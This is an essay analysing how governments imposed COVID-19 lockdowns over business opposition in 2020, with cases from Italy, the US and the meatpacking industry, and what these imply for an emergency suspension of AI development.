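# COVID-19 lockdowns as a case of government overriding business opposition, and what they imply for an emergency suspension of AI

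## What governments closed in 2020, and how the orders worked

In the first months of 2020, governments around the world closed businesses and borders and restricted public life to slow the spread of COVID-19. Many did so through lockdowns, which are sets of legally binding orders that close premises and restrict movement across a whole population, not only among the infected. *Variation in the response to COVID-19* (Cameron-Blake, Tatlow and colleagues, 2020), a comparison of the UK's four nations, leaves the word undefined because it also has looser uses. The narrow sense is more useful for discussing business because an order, unlike a request, takes the decision to close away from the firm.

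People who think about stopping AI look to the COVID-19 lockdowns because governments in 2020 halted large parts of their economies within days, at great cost to firms that had done nothing wrong. The argument is that if a state can shut restaurants, shops and factories on health grounds, it could also order an emergency AI suspension, which would halt the training, release or operation of some AI systems for a limited time because of an acute danger.

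Whether the argument holds depends on what made the closures possible. There are four main candidates: people were visibly dying, governments already had legal powers to close premises in an epidemic, ministers presented the closures as temporary, and the state compensated many of those who lost income. This compensation came mainly through furlough schemes, which paid much of the wages of workers who remained employed but were not working.

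### The first wave, January to April 2020

China acted first. At 10am on 23 January the government stopped Wuhan's buses, subway, ferries and long-distance coaches, closed the airport and railway station, and prevented residents from leaving, according to the record kept by INGSA, an international network for government science advice. Other cities in Hubei province followed. The encyclopaedia article *COVID-19 lockdown in China* gives the number of people affected as about 13 million in Wuhan and over 57 million in fifteen other cities. Sealing off a city of Wuhan's size was new, and experts disagreed at the time about whether it would work. Most of Hubei reopened on 25 March and Wuhan on 8 April.

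Italy imposed its lockdown in stages. In late February the government sealed off eleven towns in Lombardy and Veneto, with around 50,000 inhabitants. On 8 March it extended the restrictions to all of Lombardy and fourteen other provinces, covering more than 16 million people. On the evening of 9 March Prime Minister Giuseppe Conte announced that they would apply to the entire country from the next day, making this the first national lockdown anywhere. Shops could still trade, and bars and restaurants could open until six in the evening, until a decree of 11 March closed them all except sellers of food and other necessities. A further decree, in force from 23 March, two weeks into the national lockdown, suspended all industrial and commercial production outside a list of permitted activities. Factories not on the list stayed shut until 4 May.

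The United Kingdom began with advice on 16 March, when the government recommended that people work from home where they could and asked the public to avoid pubs and theatres, which could still legally open. In *Module 2 report core decision making and political governance*, Hallett, the chair of the country's public inquiry into the pandemic, treats these measures as falling short of a lockdown. On 21 March cinemas, theatres, nightclubs, casinos, gyms and similar venues had to shut, and restaurants and cafes could sell only takeaway food. Regulations that took effect the same day made this step binding in England, although Cameron-Blake and colleagues call it a recommendation. On 23 March the government told all residents to stay at home except to buy food or medicine, exercise once a day, or help elderly and vulnerable people. The regulations that gave this instruction legal force in England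 took effect three days later. Hallett found that all four governments of the UK had failed to prepare for the possibility of a mandatory lockdown.

The United States had no national lockdown order. California's governor issued the first statewide stay-at-home order on 19 March, New York's order keeping non-essential workers out of their workplaces took effect on 22 March, and by early April about forty states had told their residents to stay at home. Most states also ordered some or all non-essential businesses to close. India imposed a single national lockdown, the largest of the pandemic, which covered some 1.3 billion people. Prime Minister Narendra Modi announced it on the evening of 24 March, about four hours before it took effect.

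In *A Global Panel Database of Pandemic Policies (Oxford COVID-19 Government Response Tracker)*, Hale, Angrist and colleagues found that most of the 183 countries they compared went from light to heavy restrictions within the same two weeks in mid-March, even though their outbreaks were at very different stages. Most had not yet recorded a tenth death, and many had not recorded a tenth case. Hale and colleagues suggest that governments may have been reacting to their neighbours, or to the global response, as much as to the virus at home. Countries later eased their rules at different times, however. By the end of 2020, about four in five had relaxed their workplace closures, and two in five had gone on to tighten them again.

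### The layers of a lockdown

A lockdown consists of several kinds of order, which governments can impose and lift separately. The most widely used catalogue of these orders is the codebook of the Oxford COVID-19 Government Response Tracker, a project in which several hundred volunteers recorded each country's rules day by day. *Variation in government responses to COVID-19* (Hale, Petherick and colleagues, 2022) sets out a severity scale for each kind of measure, from no measure, through advice, to the strictest rule the coders expected to find.

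Bans on gatherings are usually the mildest restriction. The scale runs from limits on crowds of more than a thousand people to caps of ten or fewer. The first businesses affected are stadiums, concert halls and conference venues.

At the first level of the workplace closure scale, a government recommends closing or working from home. At the second, it requires this for some sectors, and at the third, for every workplace except those the authorities judge essential, such as grocery stores and doctors' surgeries. School closures have a separate scale.

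Stay-at-home orders apply to individuals, but they also keep customers away from shops and cafes that may legally open. The middle level on the codebook's scale for these orders allows exceptions for exercise, food shopping and essential trips, and the top level covers stricter rules, such as allowing a person out only once a week. The codebook lists limits on travel between regions and the closure of public transport as separate measures, though governments often imposed them together with a stay-at-home order.

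Border controls, from least to most strict, are health screening of arrivals, quarantine for travellers from high-risk places, bans on arrivals from some regions, and complete closure. Airlines and hotels could lose most of their trade because of these controls without being ordered to close.

Each country's constitution determined who issued the orders. In Italy the prime minister issued most of them by decree, but regions could add their own, and Lombardy banned outdoor exercise on 22 March. In the United States governors and some counties and cities closed premises and told people to stay at home, while the president restricted entry from China and later from most of Europe. Westminster announced the first restrictions for the whole United Kingdom, but Hallett explains that its choice to rely on public health law made each of the four nations responsible for the response in its own area.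 So garden centres reopened on 13 May in England but not until 29 May in Scotland.

The orders were short and had a common form. According to a summary in VareseNews (2020), a local news site in Lombardy, the Italian decree of 11 March applied nationwide from 12 to 25 March. It suspended retail trade, except for goods listed in an annex, as well as bars, pubs, restaurants, ice-cream parlours and pastry shops, with an exception for canteens and contract catering. A business owner could find out in a few minutes whether the decree applied. The later Italian decree on industry closed everything not on its list, including any firm its drafters had overlooked, whereas the British rules of 21 March closed only the venues they named.

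Police enforced the rules on individuals. Between 11 and 17 March, the Italian authorities stopped and checked about 700,000 people and judged that about 43,000 of them had broken the rules.

### How the Oxford index scores the orders

Researchers usually compare countries using the stringency index, which combines these measures into one number between 0 and 100. Our World in Data's *What is the COVID-19 Stringency Index?* describes it as the mean of nine scores. Eight cover the closure and movement measures: schools, workplaces, public events, gatherings, public transport, staying at home, internal movement and international travel. The ninth covers public information campaigns.

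Each score comes from a simple formula, which Hale and colleagues give as follows:

score = 100 × (v − 0.5 × (F − f)) / N

Here v is the value the coder recorded for the measure, and N is the highest value on its scale. F is 1 if coders also record how much of the country the measure covers, and 0 if they do not. They record this for every measure in the index except international travel. f is 1 if the measure applies everywhere and 0 if it applies only in some places, so a local measure loses half a point. Closing all non-essential workplaces nationwide scores 100 × 3/3 = 100, and doing so in a single region scores 100 × 2.5/3 = 83.3. The score is zero where there is no measure.

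Cameron-Blake and colleagues report that all four UK nations reached a level of "around 80" on 23 March. Applying the codebook to that week's British rules gives almost the same result. The stay-at-home code below is the one Hale and colleagues cite for the UK, and the other eight codes are reconstructions.

| Measure | British rule in late March 2020 | Code and maximum | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
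| Schools | Closed, except to vulnerable children and those of essential workers | 3 of 3 | 100 |
| Workplaces | Home working where possible; many premises shut | 3 of 3 | 100 |
| Public events | Cancelled | 2 of 2 | 100 |
| Gatherings | Banned above two people | 4 of 4 | 100 |
| Public transport | Running a reduced service | 1 of 2 | 50 |
| Staying at home | Required, with exceptions | 2 of 3 | 66.7 |
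| Internal movement | Restricted | 2 of 2 | 100 |
| International travel | No controls on arrivals | 0 of 4 | 0 |
| Public information | National campaign | 2 of 2 | 100 |

The nine scores add up to 716.7, an average of 79.6. This reading of about 80 means that the UK was at or near the top of most of the scales, with its borders open. It does not measure how much of the economy had closed or how effective the rules were.

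Scoring the workplace line takes considerable judgement. British offices and factories that did not deal with the public could keep operating, with distancing, if their staff could not work from home. A coder might reasonably score that as a 2, which would lower the index to 75.9. Italy had ordered its non-essential factories to stop, so it would score a 3 on any reading. The difference between the two scores changes the index by four points at most, though it could determine whether a manufacturer was allowed to operate.

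The stringency index misses other differences entirely. Britain and France have the same code for their stay-at-home orders in the spring of 2020, although people in France had to fill in a form before leaving the house. Where rules vary within a country, the coders record the strictest, so a national figure for the United States can reflect the rules of a few strict states. The index also does not measure enforcement or compliance, a limit that Hale and colleagues call critical. The tracker's separate index of economic support covers help for households but not for firms. The stringency index is good evidence of when governments acted and roughly how strictly, but the text of the orders is a better guide to how heavily they fell on a given industry.

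### The scale of the closures

By April 2020, governments in more than 90 countries had asked or ordered some 3.9 billion people, about half the world's population, to stay at home. Because this figure includes requests, it overstates how many people were under mandatory lockdown. Some governments, including those of Sweden, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, never imposed a national lockdown.

The economic damage was fast and large. Unemployment in the United States rose from 3.5 per cent in February to almost 15 per cent in April, the highest rate since monthly records began in 1948. In the United Kingdom, output is a better measure of the loss because the furlough scheme kept many idle workers off the unemployment count. UK GDP fell by about 22 per cent between the last quarter of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020, according to *International comparisons of the virus and activity* (2020)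 by the OBR, the country's official fiscal forecaster.

Fear of the virus also kept many people away from shops and restaurants, and would have done so without the orders. Economists disagree about how much of the fall in customer visits in the United States came from fear and how much from the orders, but some attribute most of it to fear. Many restaurants that closed by order in late March 2020 had already lost much of their trade.

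## Did governments really override business? What the word requires

A government overrides business when it imposes and enforces a measure that the affected firms oppose and had real means to resist. Almost every government that ordered closures in 2020 went ahead and enforced them, which is probably why people cite the closures so readily as proof that a state can defeat commercial interests. It is harder to establish that firms opposed the closures and had the means to resist them.

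Some closures involved no conflict, because the owners agreed that they should shut or had already done so. Other firms bargained, and a federation that wins exemptions for half its members has been overridden only on the other half. A restaurant whose customers have stopped coming has little left to lose from an order, even if its owner opposes it. Closing a bar whose owner has no lobbyist, lawyer or second site abroad does not show that a government could close a large company. An emergency AI suspension would fall on some of the richest firms in the world, so the useful precedents are the cases in which firms could fight back.

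### The means firms had

Political scientists distinguish two kinds of business power, and *Business, as usual?* (Tassinari, Panarello and colleagues, 2024) tested both on Italy's regions. Instrumental power is the influence business gets by acting, through lobbying, donations, lawsuits or publicity. Structural power is the influence it has because governments depend on it for jobs, investment and tax, even when it does not lobby. A minister who exempts a region's steelworks from lockdown without hearing from their owners is responding to structural power. Such decisions leave no letters or minutes, so researchers must infer the influence from the outcome.

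Firms had considerable instrumental power in the spring of 2020. Rasmussen (2020), in *How has Covid-19 changed lobbying activity across Europe?*, analysed records of meetings that European commissioners and their senior officials held with outside groups up to 20 May. Companies and business associations made up 64 per cent of the 505 participants in meetings about COVID-19 or the recovery. Their share was ten percentage points higher than in the same Commission's other meetings, but almost identical to their share under the previous Commission. In the United States, lobbying spending reached $903 million in the first quarter, close to a record. But much of the lobbying that Rasmussen describes concerned aid packages, travel rules and reopening dates, and the Commission did not itself order shops to close. The figures show that firms could reach officials, but not whether they got what they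 asked for.

Some employers who had access to the government still felt ignored. Carlo Bonomi, who led the Milan employers' association Assolombarda, told Corriere della Sera (2020) on 9 April that it was a pity the government had not involved employers in recent weeks. But employers' organisations had signed a workplace safety agreement with the unions and the government on 14 March. In its slides, Confindustria, Italy's main industrial lobby, describes the agreement's purpose as protecting workers while guaranteeing that production could continue.

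There was also reason to expect business to lose. Earlier research had found that firms get their way most easily on matters the public ignores, and nearly everyone was paying attention to the lockdowns. Tassinari and colleagues put public support for the lockdowns in Italy at around 70 to 80 per cent throughout the first wave. They therefore treat the closures as a hard test of business power, meaning that employers who could win on this issue could win on any other.

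### Orders and fear in American shops

The main objection to calling the lockdowns an override is that customers had left before the orders arrived. In *Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion*, Goolsbee and Syverson (2020) tried to separate the effect of the orders from that of customers choosing to stay away. They used location data from about 45 million mobile phones to count weekly visits to 2.25 million American businesses from 1 March to 16 May 2020. By mid-April visits had fallen by about 60 per cent, and a large part of that fall came before most of the orders.

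A simple before-and-after comparison blames the orders for nearly all of it. It suggests that a business under a stay-at-home order had about half the visits it would otherwise have had. But the spread of the virus both frightened customers and led officials to issue orders, so the two would have moved together even if the orders had done nothing. Goolsbee and Syverson therefore compared businesses in the same commuting zone, in the same week, on either side of a county or state line. In the Quad Cities, for example, Moline and Rock Island in Illinois were under a stay-at-home order while Davenport and Bettendorf, across the line in Iowa, were not. Their model has this form:

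ln(visits) = b + z + β × order + δ × deaths + error

Here b is a constant for each business and z is a constant for each commuting zone in each week. Order is 1 if the county has a stay-at-home order and 0 otherwise, and deaths is a transformed count of the county's COVID-19 deaths. The term z absorbs any fear shared across the commuting zone that week, so β measures the difference between counties in the same zone with and without an order.

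The estimate of β was −0.076, which means the orders reduced visits by about 7 per cent. Visits fell by about 0.9 in total on the same logarithmic scale, so the orders accounted for roughly a tenth of the decline. Goolsbee and Syverson express this as 7 percentage points out of 60.

The result held up in several checks. It was nearly the same whether the neighbouring area never had an order or had one that started at a different time. Visits fell by about 8 per cent when governments imposed orders and rose by about 5 per cent when they lifted them. The average distance customers travelled did not rise, so they were not simply driving across the border. There was also direct evidence of fear. Visits fell further where more people had died, and they fell by over 70 per cent at the busiest businesses in each industry, compared with about 45 per cent at the quietest.

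*Japan's voluntary lockdown* lists other American studies that point the same way. Gupta and colleagues, however, attributed 60 per cent of the fall in employment to state distancing policies. Goolsbee and Syverson cite this work but object that employment may have begun to fall before the policies took effect.

Estimates for particular trades better show whether governments overrode business. The 7 points are the average effect of general stay-at-home orders across every kind of business. Restrictions on restaurants and bars cut visits to them by almost 30 per cent and raised visits to food shops by 27 per cent. Orders against non-essential businesses cut visits to those businesses by about a third, while essential businesses gained. The total changed little because trade shifted from one group to the other. The average therefore does not show the real grievance of a clothes shop owner who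 had to close in April 2020 while some of the remaining customers went to a competitor that could stay open.

The border comparison may also understate the orders' effect. *What drives the effectiveness of social distancing in combating COVID-19* raises the possibility that households read a lockdown as a signal of how severe the outbreak is. If news of the Illinois order also kept people in Iowa at home, the comparison would attribute that part of the order's effect to fear.

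The data also stop at 16 May 2020. In Somerville, Massachusetts, trips to clusters of shops and restaurants were still around 70 per cent below 2019 levels that November and December, according to *The impact of COVID-19 on trips to urban amenities*, and visits were well down even at businesses that had stayed open. Somerville is only one city and had its own closure orders, so these figures do not settle how much of the later decline was voluntary. Where customers did come back, a second closure would have cost owners more than the first.

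The largest gap concerns industries whose demand held up. Goolsbee and Syverson left out factories and other workplaces where customer visits do not measure activity. A machine-parts exporter's foreign customers, for example, may continue ordering while a decree keeps its workers at home. An AI developer is more like the exporter than a restaurant, because its customers can use its product without meeting anyone.

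An order can demand more caution than even frightened people would choose. Syverson made this point to Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, saying that people take precautions only until the inconvenience outweighs their own benefit and give too little weight to those they might infect. A firm and its customers can therefore both want to carry on when the government has good reason to stop them.

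### The closed zone that Bergamo did not get

The clearest case of firms opposing a closure in early 2020 comes from Alzano Lombardo and Nembro, where the closure did not happen. They are neighbouring industrial towns in the province of Bergamo, north-east of Milan. Estimates of the number of firms there range from just over 300 to nearly 400. After doctors found Italy's first home-grown case in the province of Lodi on 21 February, the government quickly sealed off ten towns in that area. Alzano and Nembro recorded their first cases on 23 February but stayed open.

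On 28 February the Bergamo branch of the business lobby Confindustria launched a social media campaign in English, #Bergamoisrunning, to reassure foreign clients. According to the Associated Press report *Many failures combined to unleash death on Italy's Lombardy* (Winfield, 2020), the branch insisted that the outbreak was no worse than elsewhere, that aggressive testing had created a "misleading sensation", and that steel production was unaffected. Confindustria's regional branch ran a similar campaign under the slogan #Yeswework.

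By 3 March the province had 423 known cases, 58 of them in Nembro and 26 in Alzano, according to the news site Blitz Quotidiano. That day the government's expert advisory panel proposed sealing off both towns on the Lodi model, according to minutes reported by the Italian news agency ANSA (2020). The head of Bergamo's doctors' association told Winfield that the army was in place and ready to do it. Instead, on 8 March, the government put the whole of Lombardy under softer restrictions that left factories open. The two towns were never sealed off separately, and the province soon suffered one of the worst death tolls in Europe.

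There is good evidence that industry opposed the zone. Marco Bonometti, who led Confindustria's Lombardy branch, told prosecutors that he had never considered it essential to close the area's industry, Blitz Quotidiano reported. *Basta con l'assistenzialismo, ora nuovi contratti di lavoro* (Fontanelli, 2020), a magazine interview that the lobby put on its own website, describes him as having opposed the zone. In another interview, *Abbiamo solo provato a evitare la chiusura di tutte le aziende* (Rigatelli, 2020), however, Bonometti denied any pressure over the two towns and said that the idea under discussion had been to close the provinces of Bergamo and Brescia. He said the industrialists had only tried to prevent the closure of every company, and that the politicians had made the decisions.

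It is much less certain that the opposition caused the delay. Unions and some mayors told Winfield that Confindustria had exerted enormous pressure against lockdowns and production shutdowns. Domani's *Le accuse a Fontana e Conte della procura di Bergamo* (2023), based on unpublished witness statements, also describes business owners pressing against drastic measures to protect production. But Giorgio Gori, the mayor of Bergamo, who had at first supported #Bergamoisrunning, told the city council in June 2020 that he had heard understandable worries from firms but no pressure, Blitz Quotidiano reported. He blamed hesitation in Rome and a lack of engagement by Lombardy's president, Attilio Fontana.

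Another explanation is confusion over who had authority. The lead prosecutor said early in the investigation that the decision appeared to belong to the national government, while Prime Minister Conte's office pointed to rules that let regions close towns themselves, according to iNFOnews. Domani concluded that neither the government nor the region had asked for a closed zone around Bergamo at the end of February. Information also moved slowly. Judges who cleared Conte and the former health minister of culpable homicide in June 2023 found no sign that Conte had known about the situation in the two towns before 2 March. ANSA's *Immediate red zone extension wd have been unreasonable* (2023) reports that the judges thought it unreasonable to expect a closed zone the same day. That finding concerns criminal liability on one date and does not explain the five days between the experts' proposal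 and the regional lockdown.

Firms therefore opposed this closure and had the means to fight it, and the state did not impose it, which is the reverse of an override. Business probably helped to delay the state, but the conflicting testimony does not prove that lobbying was decisive. Structural power could have produced the same hesitation without lobbying, because officials in Rome knew that Lombardy accounts for about 21 per cent of Italy's GDP. Andrea Crisanti, a microbiologist who advised the neighbouring Veneto region, acknowledged that Lombardy's economic weight had made a total shutdown hard, and thought that politics had probably prevented one.

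### The factory closure three weeks later

Confindustria had argued against shutting factories, but the decree on industry that took effect on 23 March closed many of them. Barry (2020) notes in *In drastic move, Italy shuts most factories to halt virus* that no other developed Western country had yet idled most of its industry. Vincenzo Boccia, Confindustria's national president, warned that closing 70 per cent of firms would cost 100 billion euros every thirty days, according to ANSA's *We'll lose 100bn a mt-Confindustria* (2020). The 70 per cent figure was probably too high, since a government estimate that Confindustria circulated a week later put 49.4 per cent of firms, with 51 per cent of workers, in sectors that could stay open.

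This case comes closest to meeting all three tests. The country's most powerful business group objected in public and had direct access to ministers, but the closure went ahead and lasted until 4 May. In April the northern employers' federations warned that their four main regions produced 45 per cent of Italian GDP and that the country risked shutting down its engines for good, but the government did not bring the general reopening forward. Istat, the national statistics office, found that industrial output in April was 42.5 per cent lower than a year earlier, although weak demand accounts for some of the fall.

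The override was less complete than it first appears. The government had the support of organised labour. Workers had struck over the open factories, and the three main unions had threatened a general strike. Ministers, unions and employers negotiated the final decree in heated talks, and unions then won further limits on call centres and plastic packaging production (Medical Xpress, 2020). Firms outside the permitted list could apply to the local prefect, the central government's representative in each province, and several continued to operate. Part of industry had also stopped before it had to. Fiat Chrysler had already shut most of its Italian production, and Ferrari was converting part of a factory to help make respirators.

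### Business influence across regions and countries

Bergamo could be an exception, so it helps to know whether closures were generally looser or later where business was stronger. Tassinari and colleagues scored the rules in Italy's 21 regions and autonomous provinces each week from February to June 2020, on an index that included local exemptions for particular industries. They measured instrumental power using 28,331 tweets about COVID-19 from the regional branches of four employers' organisations and three unions. They used software to identify the negative tweets, and treated those from employers as pressure against restrictions and those from unions as pressure for more. They measured structural power by manufacturing's share of each region's output and employment.

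Regions where employers complained more had looser rules two weeks later, after allowing for deaths and the governing party. Union pressure had only a weak effect. The employer effect was consistent but small. Going from no employer pressure to the highest level in the data lowers the strictness index by about two points. For comparison, regions scored between 41 and 47 in one of the strictest weeks. Complaints on Twitter are a rough measure of lobbying, most of which takes place in private, and the study does not show how the complaints reached decision makers.

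Manufacturing's weight in the local economy made no measurable difference. Tassinari and colleagues suggest that the industrial north was also hit first and hardest, so fear of the epidemic outweighed concern for output. The result also calls for caution because a comparison between regions cannot detect an influence that acted on all of them at once, and the national government made the decision to leave factories open until 23 March.

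Researchers looked for structural influence at the national level by comparing 125 countries, excluding China. They counted the days from each country's first confirmed case to its first compulsory closure of workplaces, schools or public transport, or its first restriction on movement. They also built an index of how far a country's institutions favour shareholders over workers and other groups, using five World Economic Forum indicators on matters such as property rights, wage flexibility and workers' rights. A country one standard deviation more shareholder-oriented took about 28 per cent longer to act, or roughly three days on an average of eleven. The link was stronger under right-wing governments and too weak to distinguish from chance under left-wing ones.

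This finding fits the idea of structural power, but it is weak evidence for it. The index describes institutions and doesn't record whether firms opposed a closure or lobbied against it. The data also count a school closure as a lockdown, even though it shuts no business. A more serious problem is that most governments acted in the same two weeks of March, as Hale and colleagues found, so the number of days since the first case depends heavily on when a country detected that case. A country that tested early would appear slow, and the researchers allowed for air travel but not for testing. Their sample also included only countries that imposed some closure, so they can show at most that business-friendly institutions delayed closures, not that they prevented them.

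### Which firms governments overrode

Italian manufacturers outside the permitted list, above all exporters with orders to fill, are the best example of override. Bonometti told Rigatelli that for firms in international supply chains, a closure meant losing contracts and, for some, closing permanently. Stefano Scaglia, the head of Bergamo's employers, called public health the primary good in Corriere della Sera's *Per ripartire servono linee guida a livello nazionale* (2020), but added that one more day of closure could decide whether a company survived. The government kept these firms shut for six weeks. However, it closed them a month after the first home-grown case, with the unions threatening a general strike if it did not.

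American shops that states classed as non-essential are a partial case of government overriding business. The orders took a substantial share of their remaining trade, so owners had reason to object, but phone data cannot show how many did or what they could have done about it. Small shops and bars were generally far less able to resist than Confindustria.

Much of the travel and entertainment business went along with the lockdown orders in the spring of 2020, or had no trade left to protect. Italian tourism had been at a standstill for a month by late March, and visits to American theatres fell by well over 90 per cent. Some owners may have resented the orders, and a number of businesses openly defied later ones, but in the first weeks the orders mostly closed businesses that customers were already avoiding out of fear.

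Lockdown orders divided the retail and food sectors because they took customers away from restaurants and sent them to grocers. Italian industry was also divided, with carmakers stopping production voluntarily while a national federation fought to keep production going. These splits made the closures easier to impose, because a government does not face united opposition from business when some firms gain from their competitors' closure.

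## Which industries escaped closure and which did not

In the United States and Italy, officials wrote lists within days that determined which firms had to close. Businesses whose work they judged necessary were classed as essential and could stay open. Hospitals and grocers clearly qualified. For many other trades, the decision depended on where the firm was, how officials classified its industry and, to some extent, who represented it in the capital. Airlines and cruise lines instead lost their business because governments stopped their passengers at the border or their ships in port.

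### How officials wrote the lists

The first American restrictions, in mid-March 2020, applied to the kinds of business that seemed most likely to spread the virus. From 19 March, when California closed its non-essential businesses, most states instead closed every business they had not listed as essential, according to the Regulatory Transparency Project's *Ten Reforms to Spur Coronavirus Recovery*.

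Most governors had a federal model to work from. On 19 March the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, part of the Department of Homeland Security, published guidance on which workers were essential. It was based on the sixteen sectors that the government already classed as critical infrastructure, meaning systems whose loss would have a debilitating effect on national security. They include health care, food, energy, banking, chemicals, defence manufacturing, and communications and information technology, as the law firm Crowell & Moring explains in *Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency Issues Guidance on Essential Critical Infrastructure Workers*. Slaughterhouses qualified on the same terms as power stations, because the classification considers how much damage the loss of a sector would do and takes no account of how easily a virus spreads among its workers.

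The federal guidance was advisory, and states and localities were responsible for deciding which businesses to close and which to designate essential, as the National Governors Association explained in *Overview of State Actions on Business Closure and Personal Movement Restrictions* (2020), a memo to governors' offices. Natter (2020) found in *What makes a business essential?* that the results varied widely. California adopted the whole federal list and added its wine industry. Pennsylvania closed its liquor stores, while New York kept them open and closed its gun shops. Bicycle shops could stay open in New York but not in Ohio, and golfers could play in Virginia but not in neighboring Maryland.

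By a Brookings Institution estimate that Natter cites, the federal list covered as many as 62 million workers, or more than a third of the American payroll. It also grew under pressure. The first version left out coal, and the department added it after mining groups argued that hospitals needed reliable power. The department added gun makers, gun shops and shooting ranges in a revised version after the National Shooting Sports Foundation lobbied for them. Laundries joined the list after a laundry equipment company hired the lobbying firm Ballard Partners, although they had a good hygiene argument and might have been added without lobbying. Beer, wine and liquor groups had failed to win a national designation by mid-April, as had vape shops.

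Some firms used the courts instead of lobbyists. The National Rifle Association sued New York and several Californian cities over the closure of gun shops, and New Jersey's governor lifted a ban on gun sales after the group sued there. Gun shops could invoke a constitutional right that hairdressers and bookshops did not have in the same form.

Staying open helped a firm's revenue but exposed its staff to the virus. In Pennsylvania, workers the state classed as essential were 55 per cent more likely to test positive than non-essential workers, according to *The Impact of the Nonessential Business Closure Policy on COVID-19 Infection Rates*. Health and care workers accounted for much but not all of the difference. Dependent family members who lived with an essential worker were 17 per cent more likely to test positive.

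Italy's government wrote one list of permitted activities for the whole country. The annex to its decree of 22 March identified them by their codes in ATECO, the statistics office's classification of firms by what they produce. The weakness of this method is that the codes don't show who a firm's customers are. A factory making industrial valves may supply both a shipyard and a maker of hospital ventilators. The decree therefore let unlisted firms keep working if they supplied a listed activity. They only had to notify the prefect, and could continue unless ordered to stop.

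Italy's list of industries allowed to stay open lasted three days. Unions objected that employers had widened it during the weekend's negotiations, and on 25 March the minister for economic development issued a narrower one. Italian employers at least had to negotiate alongside organised unions, whereas American trade groups mostly lobbied without anyone arguing the opposite case.

### Campaign donations and essential status

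Crosson and Parinandi (2021), in *Essential or Expedient?*, tested whether governors systematically favoured industries that had given them money, using the first version of each state's lockdown order. As they explain in Good Authority's *Industries that gave to a governor's campaign*, they sorted the businesses in the orders into 99 categories from the standard North American industry classification to compare how different governors had treated the same industry. They then looked up which industries had given to each governor's most recent campaign. A donation from Walmart, for example, counted as support from general merchandise stores. Fifty governors and 99 categories gave 4,950 governor-industry pairs.

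Governors' closure orders were a good test of whether donations affect policy. Political scientists have struggled to find any effect of donations on legislation, possibly because a donor would have to win over two chambers and an executive. A governor decided alone which businesses were essential, so a closed industry knew whom to blame.

Industries that had donated received the designation at a rate about 10 per cent higher than similar industries that had not. Crosson and Parinandi controlled for six other factors, including the governor's party, Donald Trump's share of the state's 2016 vote and the number of COVID-19 cases before the order. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, reports their tentative estimate that donations could account for around 250 designations. The 10 per cent therefore seems to mean ten percentage points, which would produce that total if about half the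 pairs involved donations. If it meant a tenth of the usual rate, donors would have to be far more common.

Governors did not treat industries better for donating only to them, or worse for donating to their opponents. This counts against a direct exchange of money for favours. It fits better with politically active industries doing well in general, in which case donations may partly be a proxy for phone calls and meetings that are missing from the data.

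The main rival explanation is that essential industries also donate more. A large employer may give to every campaign, and a governor may keep it open because it employs so many people. Crosson and Parinandi acknowledge this possibility and say that their result is a correlation. Two breakdowns of the data are relevant here. The Cato Institute describes one by state, in which the link appeared whether or not the governor's order cited the federal guidance. Good Authority describes one by industry, in which donations seemed to matter only for industries that the guidance left out.

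The two findings can both be true, because a governor who cited the federal list still had to decide about every trade missing from it, and donors could have had an advantage in those decisions. But neither split rules out the rival explanation. If nearly every state kept the federally listed industries open, there was little variation among them for donations to explain, whether or not money mattered. A large employer missing from the list might also both donate and stay open because of its size.

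The study's coding of industries is also open to some doubt. Crosson and Parinandi write that no state declared information technology essential, which is hard to reconcile with California's adoption of a federal list that included it. Their categories may be narrower than their names. The study is reasonable evidence that donors did better in borderline cases, but it doesn't show how much of that advantage came from the money itself.

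### The meat plants

Meatpacking is the best-documented case of an industry using its access to government to stay open. Most of the evidence comes from *Now to Get Rid of Those Pesky Health Departments!* (2022), a report by the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis, whose staff reviewed more than 151,000 pages of documents. Democrats controlled the subcommittee, and the industry said the report distorted the truth, according to the trade publication Feed Strategy. But the report relies heavily on the companies' own emails, and the news organisation ProPublica had independently obtained documents showing that the industry's trade group sent the Trump administration a draft order much like the one the president signed.

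The plants had some of the worst outbreaks in the country. Workers stood close together on fast production lines. At the five largest companies, more than 59,000 workers caught the virus in the first year and at least 269 died. One study the subcommittee cites linked the plants to 6 to 8 per cent of all American cases by late July 2020, mostly through spread into the surrounding towns.

On 18 March an industry representative asked Mindy Brashears, the Agriculture Department's under secretary for food safety, for clear guidance that meat plants were exempt from quarantines and curfews. Brashears replied that one of the department's two most senior officials had already spoken to the vice-president about it. Federal guidance issued the next day covered meat workers, and the representative told colleagues it reflected their work with officials. But food was already one of the sixteen critical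 sectors, so the plants would probably have qualified without the request.

The designation did not protect them from local health officials. In April officials in Colorado, South Dakota and Iowa pressed plants with outbreaks to close or cut production, and an industry representative complained that the industry's "friends at USDA" could not stop it. On 11 April Smithfield's chief executive, Ken Sullivan, wrote to his counterpart at Tyson about a possible presidential order. Within two days Tyson's lawyers had a draft that relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. The companies wanted protection from state and local closures and from lawsuits by workers who fell ill.

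Some in the industry thought this unwise. An executive at the sausage maker Johnsonville warned that it could look like "production at any cost", and the American Farm Bureau Federation refused to put the request in writing. Agriculture Department officials doubted that governors would accept a federal order overriding them, but on 21 April they asked to see a draft. Over the next week, the companies held calls with the White House, including several with the president's chief of staff, and President Trump signed the order on 28 April.

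The public argument for the order was that the country might run short of meat. Sullivan had announced on 12 April that closing a Smithfield plant was pushing the nation "perilously close to the edge". Three days later Smithfield asked industry representatives to state publicly that there was plenty of meat, enough to export. Companies held 622 million pounds of frozen pork at the end of March, and pork exports in April were higher than in April of any of the previous three years. Production slowed for a time that spring, and some shops may have had empty shelves despite the national totals, but the subcommittee found that industry representatives who looked for shortages could not find any.

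The order was weaker than many people assumed. *Executive Order 13917* (2020) directed the agriculture secretary to take "all appropriate action" to keep plants operating in line with federal safety guidance, and gave him the president's powers to prioritize contracts and allocate materials. Nothing in it stopped a state or county from closing a plant. A career official at the Agriculture Department told the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis that the order was "dead letter law" unless the secretary took further steps.

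Federal officials and the companies nevertheless used it as if it settled the matter. This failed in Milwaukee, where city and state officials challenged the department's legal position over a Cargill plant in early May, and Cargill staff noted that the department could not defend it. In Merced County, California, it delayed a closure by a few days. At least 392 workers at a Foster Farms chicken plant had caught the virus and eight had died when the county ordered the plant to stop in August. Brashears called the county, and her office claimed that the Defense Production Act prevented a closure. The department eventually gave way and asked only for a 48-hour delay. The plant suspended work on 31 August.

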